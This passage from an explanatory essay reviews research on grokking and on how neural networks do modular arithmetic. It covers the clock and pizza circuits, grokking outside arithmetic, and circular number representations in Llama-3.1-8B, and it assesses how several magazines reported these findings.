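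Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the circuits do not differ much. Under the clock account, all pairs with the same sum should sit at one point on a circle after the attention stage, whereas under the pizza account the pairs should be spread over a disc. The team examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's team had released, and found nearly identical discs in both. It then trained 703 networks of each design. With both normal and fixed attention, neurons tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong's team had treated as a sign of the pizza. The team concludes that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

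The downloaded network is the strongest evidence against the older view, since it rules out the possibility that the McGill team had trained the wrong kind of network. But a result in the paper's appendix supports the older view. Zhong's team had also measured whether small changes to a's position and to b's position affect the scores in the same way. They should in a pizza, because it simply adds the two positions, but generally should not in a clock. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated this measurement over every combination of inputs and answers, the two designs still differed strongly on average, although some individual networks overlapped. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix's statement that the two are very close "under all metrics". The team also found a few neurons in the networks with normal attention that responded directly to the sum a + b, as a clock requires.

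Most of Nanda's evidence holds whichever side is right, because the deletion tests and the formula for the scores concern the network's output, where both sides expect something close to cos(w(a+b−c)). The two sides disagree about the step before that, particularly how much of the multiplication is done by attention. Nanda's team measured the neurons' signals after the neurons had blocked negative values, and the McGill group measured them before. The blocking can itself create products of waves, so the two sets of measurements conflict less than they seem to.

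When Quanta's article came out, published research described two distinct algorithms, and Ananthaswamy reported this correctly. He also quoted Liu's explanation that both use circles but differ in "how they leverage these sines and cosines". The McGill group now disputes that difference.

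## Larger networks and the wider press coverage

The clock and pizza networks are tiny by current standards, and Ananthaswamy cautions in Quanta Magazine that the findings might not hold in bigger ones. Almost everything in his article concerns modular arithmetic, so readers could easily conclude that nobody had seen grokking anywhere else, although several groups had by April 2024.

### Images, molecules and four weights

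In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking with film reviews, molecules and pictures of handwritten digits. Ananthaswamy quotes Liu and Michaud but does not mention this work.

The researchers had to change the usual training setup to get the effect. For the digits, they kept only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection, and multiplied the network's random starting weights by a constant. The network then fitted its training images quickly but improved on the test images much later. For the reviews, they used 1,000 examples and starting weights six times the normal size. That network fitted its data within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000. For the molecules, they used 200 examples and tripled the starting weights, and the test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000. None of the three tasks showed a delay with normal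 starting weights.

The late improvement was usually less dramatic than in arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark explain that a network with a poor internal representation of digits can still classify about 95% of them correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. In modular addition, a network with a poor representation of the numbers does no better than chance. The researchers also concede that enlarging the starting weights "seems a bit artificial".

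Grokking does not require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown value from its similarity to known ones, and in linear regression, which only adds up weighted inputs. Their linear model had four weights and two training examples. They set the starting weight to 0.0005 for the one useful input and 0.9 for each of the three distracting inputs. Test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy for about the first 1,000 passes through the data and caught up by about pass 2,000.

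Miller and colleagues say that grokking in a linear model needed very specific circumstances, but it happened in a model that has no hidden procedure to discover, since training can only move weight from the distracting inputs to the useful one. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has come to understand something.

Quanta's caution was right about size but too narrow about tasks. Judging by its layer sizes, the digit network in *Omnigrok* had about 200,000 weights, half as many as OpenAI's transformer. The article could have added a sentence saying that grokking was not limited to arithmetic, with the qualification that researchers had mostly found it in other tasks by cutting the data or starting the network in an unusual state.

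### A language model and a board game

MIT Technology Review opened its March 2024 feature on large language models with grokking. According to the feature, OpenAI's researchers wanted a model that could add any two numbers, and they eventually "trained a language model to add two numbers". The term "language model" is correct in a narrow technical sense, since the network was a transformer that predicted the next symbol in a string, but it was not trained on sentences in any language. The feature leaves out that the addition task used only 97 numbers and that the sums wrapped round.

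The feature later discusses models with up to 2.5 million times as many parameters as OpenAI's grokking network, so a reader could easily overestimate that network's size. To its credit, the feature says that grokking happens "in certain cases" and quotes a researcher who sees no consensus about the cause. It also explains that researchers study small models because large ones are too complex, and that theories about small models may not apply to large ones. The feature never says that the grokking network was small, though a careful reader could infer it from this explanation.

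A more specific claim appeared in The Decoder's *Grokking in machine learning*, a 2023 summary of the explainer by Google's researchers. It reports that researchers had since reproduced grokking "in various tests, such as Othello-GPT". Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Pearce and colleagues list the Othello paper among their references but never say that the network grokked. (Martin Wattenberg is a co-author of both.)

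In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million randomly generated games and tested it on about 3.8 million others. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the network again. The error rate in the test was still only 0.02%. They could also read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and altering this activity changed the predicted moves.

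This is good evidence that the network generalized and kept track of the board. But the argument does not involve a delay between fitting the training games and predicting new ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models and again asked whether they represent the board.

The Decoder's mistake probably comes from its definition of grokking as the point where a model stops repeating its training data and "actually builds a model of the problem". Othello-GPT fits that description well. But the definition leaves out the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, which made the OpenAI result surprising.

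The Decoder also writes that grokking can occur in larger models and that researchers can in some cases predict it reliably. Pearce and colleagues had been more careful. They said that others had found grokking in more complex tasks, that the largest models might be grokking many things at different speeds, and that attempts to predict it were promising. The Decoder does quote their warning that grokking is a "contingent phenomenon", and it lists as an open question whether methods from small models will work on large ones.

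### Altered images and a Shakespeare model

Sandrine Ceurstemont's 2024 article in Communications of the ACM makes the broadest claims of the three, saying that OpenAI's network became nearly perfect at predicting patterns "in all types of test data". This goes further than Quanta's "any test data" and is wrong for the same reason. Ceurstemont describes the arithmetic more accurately than MIT Technology Review, explaining that the network had to give the remainder after dividing by a prime number.

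Most of the article concerns *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024). The researchers mainly trained networks to recognize images, and most of these networks did well on ordinary test images without a long delay. The delay appeared when the researchers tested them on altered images. Throughout training, they calculated which small pixel changes to each test image were most likely to make the network misclassify it, then scored the network on the altered image. The test therefore changed along with the network.

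In Humayun and colleagues' leading example, accuracy on altered images began to climb after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy after about 200,000. They call this "delayed robustness" and count it as a new form of grokking. Under the usual definition, most of these networks did not grok, because they generalized without a delay and only became robust much later. The study shows grokking in the usual sense only in modular addition and in a digit-recognition network whose starting weights the team had multiplied by eight, as in *Omnigrok*.

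To her credit, Ceurstemont explains that the team switched to a more extreme test because researchers had not seen grokking on standard test sets for these image collections. But her description of the changes as added "noise" is misleading, because noise is random and these changes were calculated to cause errors.

The article also leaves out a result that undermines the word "always" in the paper's title. Humayun and colleagues trained all their main networks without batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training. When they added it, the late rise in robustness disappeared or came much later. They write that modern high-performing networks use batch normalization "nearly universally".

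Communications of the ACM reported that the team also saw grokking in a "large language model." This was a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads, trained to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's text. The paper gives no parameter count. The model had six times as many layers as OpenAI's grokking network, but few readers would think of a program that learns Shakespeare letter by letter as a large language model. For the test, the researchers altered the lists of numbers that represent characters inside the network, not the text itself, so there was no altered text for a person to read.

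The inflated label came from the researchers. Humayun and colleagues captioned the relevant graph "Delayed robustness in LLMs", and *Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation*, a related workshop paper, also refers to large language models in its abstract. A journalist who repeats the researchers' term is hardly careless, but asking about the model's size would have helped.

### Do large language models generalize late?

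All this coverage tends to confuse whether large models show the long delay with whether they calculate the way the small networks do. A model could learn arithmetic without the delay and still use circles, or learn it after a delay and use another method, so each question needs its own evidence.

The delay in grokking is hard to define for a language model. OpenAI trained its network on the same examples repeatedly, so for a long time the network fit the training data but failed on new examples. Developers train a language model on most of its text about once during pretraining, the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word. Each new passage is in effect a test, so there may never be a time when the model fits its training data but fails on new text.

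Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a delay between memorization and generalization anyway. They studied ten copies of OLMoE, saved at even intervals during training. OLMoE is a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 17,000 times as many as OpenAI's grokking network. They counted a training passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each copy to follow instructions, then tested it on standard questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge.

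They conclude that the familiar kind of grokking, in which a model memorizes most of its data and later improves on most of the test, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". They instead report "local" grokking. They grouped training passages by when the model had memorized them and test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, the test score jumped well after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off.

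This evidence is weaker than it looks in the graphs. If researchers group questions by the moment the model gets them right, the score for each group is bound to jump at that moment. Li, Fan and Zhou also concentrated on passages the model had memorized early, which leaves more time for any matching improvement to come later. Some passages counted as memorized before the model had seen them, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalization. Their data do show that a model's abilities can keep improving after its loss on particular passages stops falling, which is interesting but different from what happened in modular arithmetic.

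Some writers have made broader claims without measurements. The 2026 book *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that high-quality text is running out and presents grokking as a sign that longer training on the same data could take models from memorization to understanding. The small experiments offer only limited support for this, since extra training helped Nanda's networks only when their training data included enough of the addition table.

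*Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, 2026) does not settle the matter. It examines whether grokking changes how much accuracy a network gains for the energy it uses. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher trained one small network on addition modulo 113 and another on handwritten digits, for up to 20,000 passes through the data. At a random point after the 5,000th pass, they switched on a technique from Prieto's team, and on average the networks grokked about 40 to 80 passes later. The paper reports no appreciable rise in efficiency when the networks grokked.

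That result also calls for caution. Their measure divides the average of training and test accuracy by all the energy used so far. If test accuracy went from near zero to near 100% within 80 passes, the measure should almost double, because total energy would barely have changed. Such a rise could easily be invisible on a graph that starts thousands of times higher. Neither network was large, so the paper has no bearing on language models.

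As of late 2026, there is little evidence for a long delay in large language models. Researchers can use saved copies of a model to see the order in which abilities appeared, but not what caused that order, because nobody reruns the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model dozens of times with one setting changed, as researchers do with small networks. Test questions may also have leaked into the training text, although Li, Fan and Zhou tried to filter them out with a statistical method.

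### Do large language models add on circles?

The evidence is much better here because researchers can experiment on a trained model. Since Quanta's article appeared, several teams have found that language models represent numbers with the same kind of waves as the small networks. Another group, which included Michaud, found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A natural guess is that such a model answers "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway around the circle of months.

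Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this guess on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and found it was wrong. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February.

They showed this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one question to another. When they copied activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both stand for September.

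The addition does use circles, but they follow the decimal system, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. The sums 14 and 26 both mean February and would share a point on a twelve-step circle, but on Llama's ten-step circle they are at 4 and 6. The small networks also combined several circles, but each was built around the modulus, so the sum wrapped as part of the addition. Llama has to wrap the sum afterwards, and does not do so very reliably. It answered 82% of month questions correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most of its errors were in cases that ran past December. It could not do modular arithmetic even when Feucht and colleagues asked for it explicitly.

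Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of one layer. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24% when the team switched off these neurons, but only to 86% when they switched off all the others in that part of the layer. The same kind of deletion test made Nanda's account convincing, and here the team applied it to a model some 20,000 times the size of OpenAI's network.

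Llama also contains the twelve-month circle, but the circle appears at the position where the model forms its answer only several layers after the addition has begun. So finding a circle in a network does not show that the network uses it to calculate.

An overlapping team has since tried to improve the model by tidying its circles. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used 1,074 month questions, some with intervals of up to 95 months. They trained one version of Llama on the correct answers. They trained another only to move its internal points for the starting month and the interval closer to perfect decimal circles, without ever training it on an answer. As a further check, they copied the tidied circles into the original model:

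| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Month questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% |
| Trained only to tidy its circles | 73.3% |
| Original, with tidied circles copied in | 37.3% |

The third row strongly supports the idea that the circles matter, since training the model to improve them doubled its accuracy. But the last row shows that the circles alone do not account for the improvement. Training had also changed something else in the model, and Todd and colleagues recovered most of the gain only when they copied over the 16 directions of internal activity that had changed most.

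This fits the argument by the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, that a language model's answer usually comes from many mechanisms working in parallel. Some are more reliable than others, and several different combinations may be enough for the same task. A researcher who finds one working circuit in such a model may therefore have found only one of the ways it adds. Feucht and colleagues are similarly careful about their findings. They studied one model and three kinds of cycle, did not test subtraction, and did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

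They examined only the finished model, so their experiments also don't show whether Llama learned to add long after it had memorized particular sums. To test that, researchers would need copies of the model saved during training and a set of sums they knew were not in its training data.
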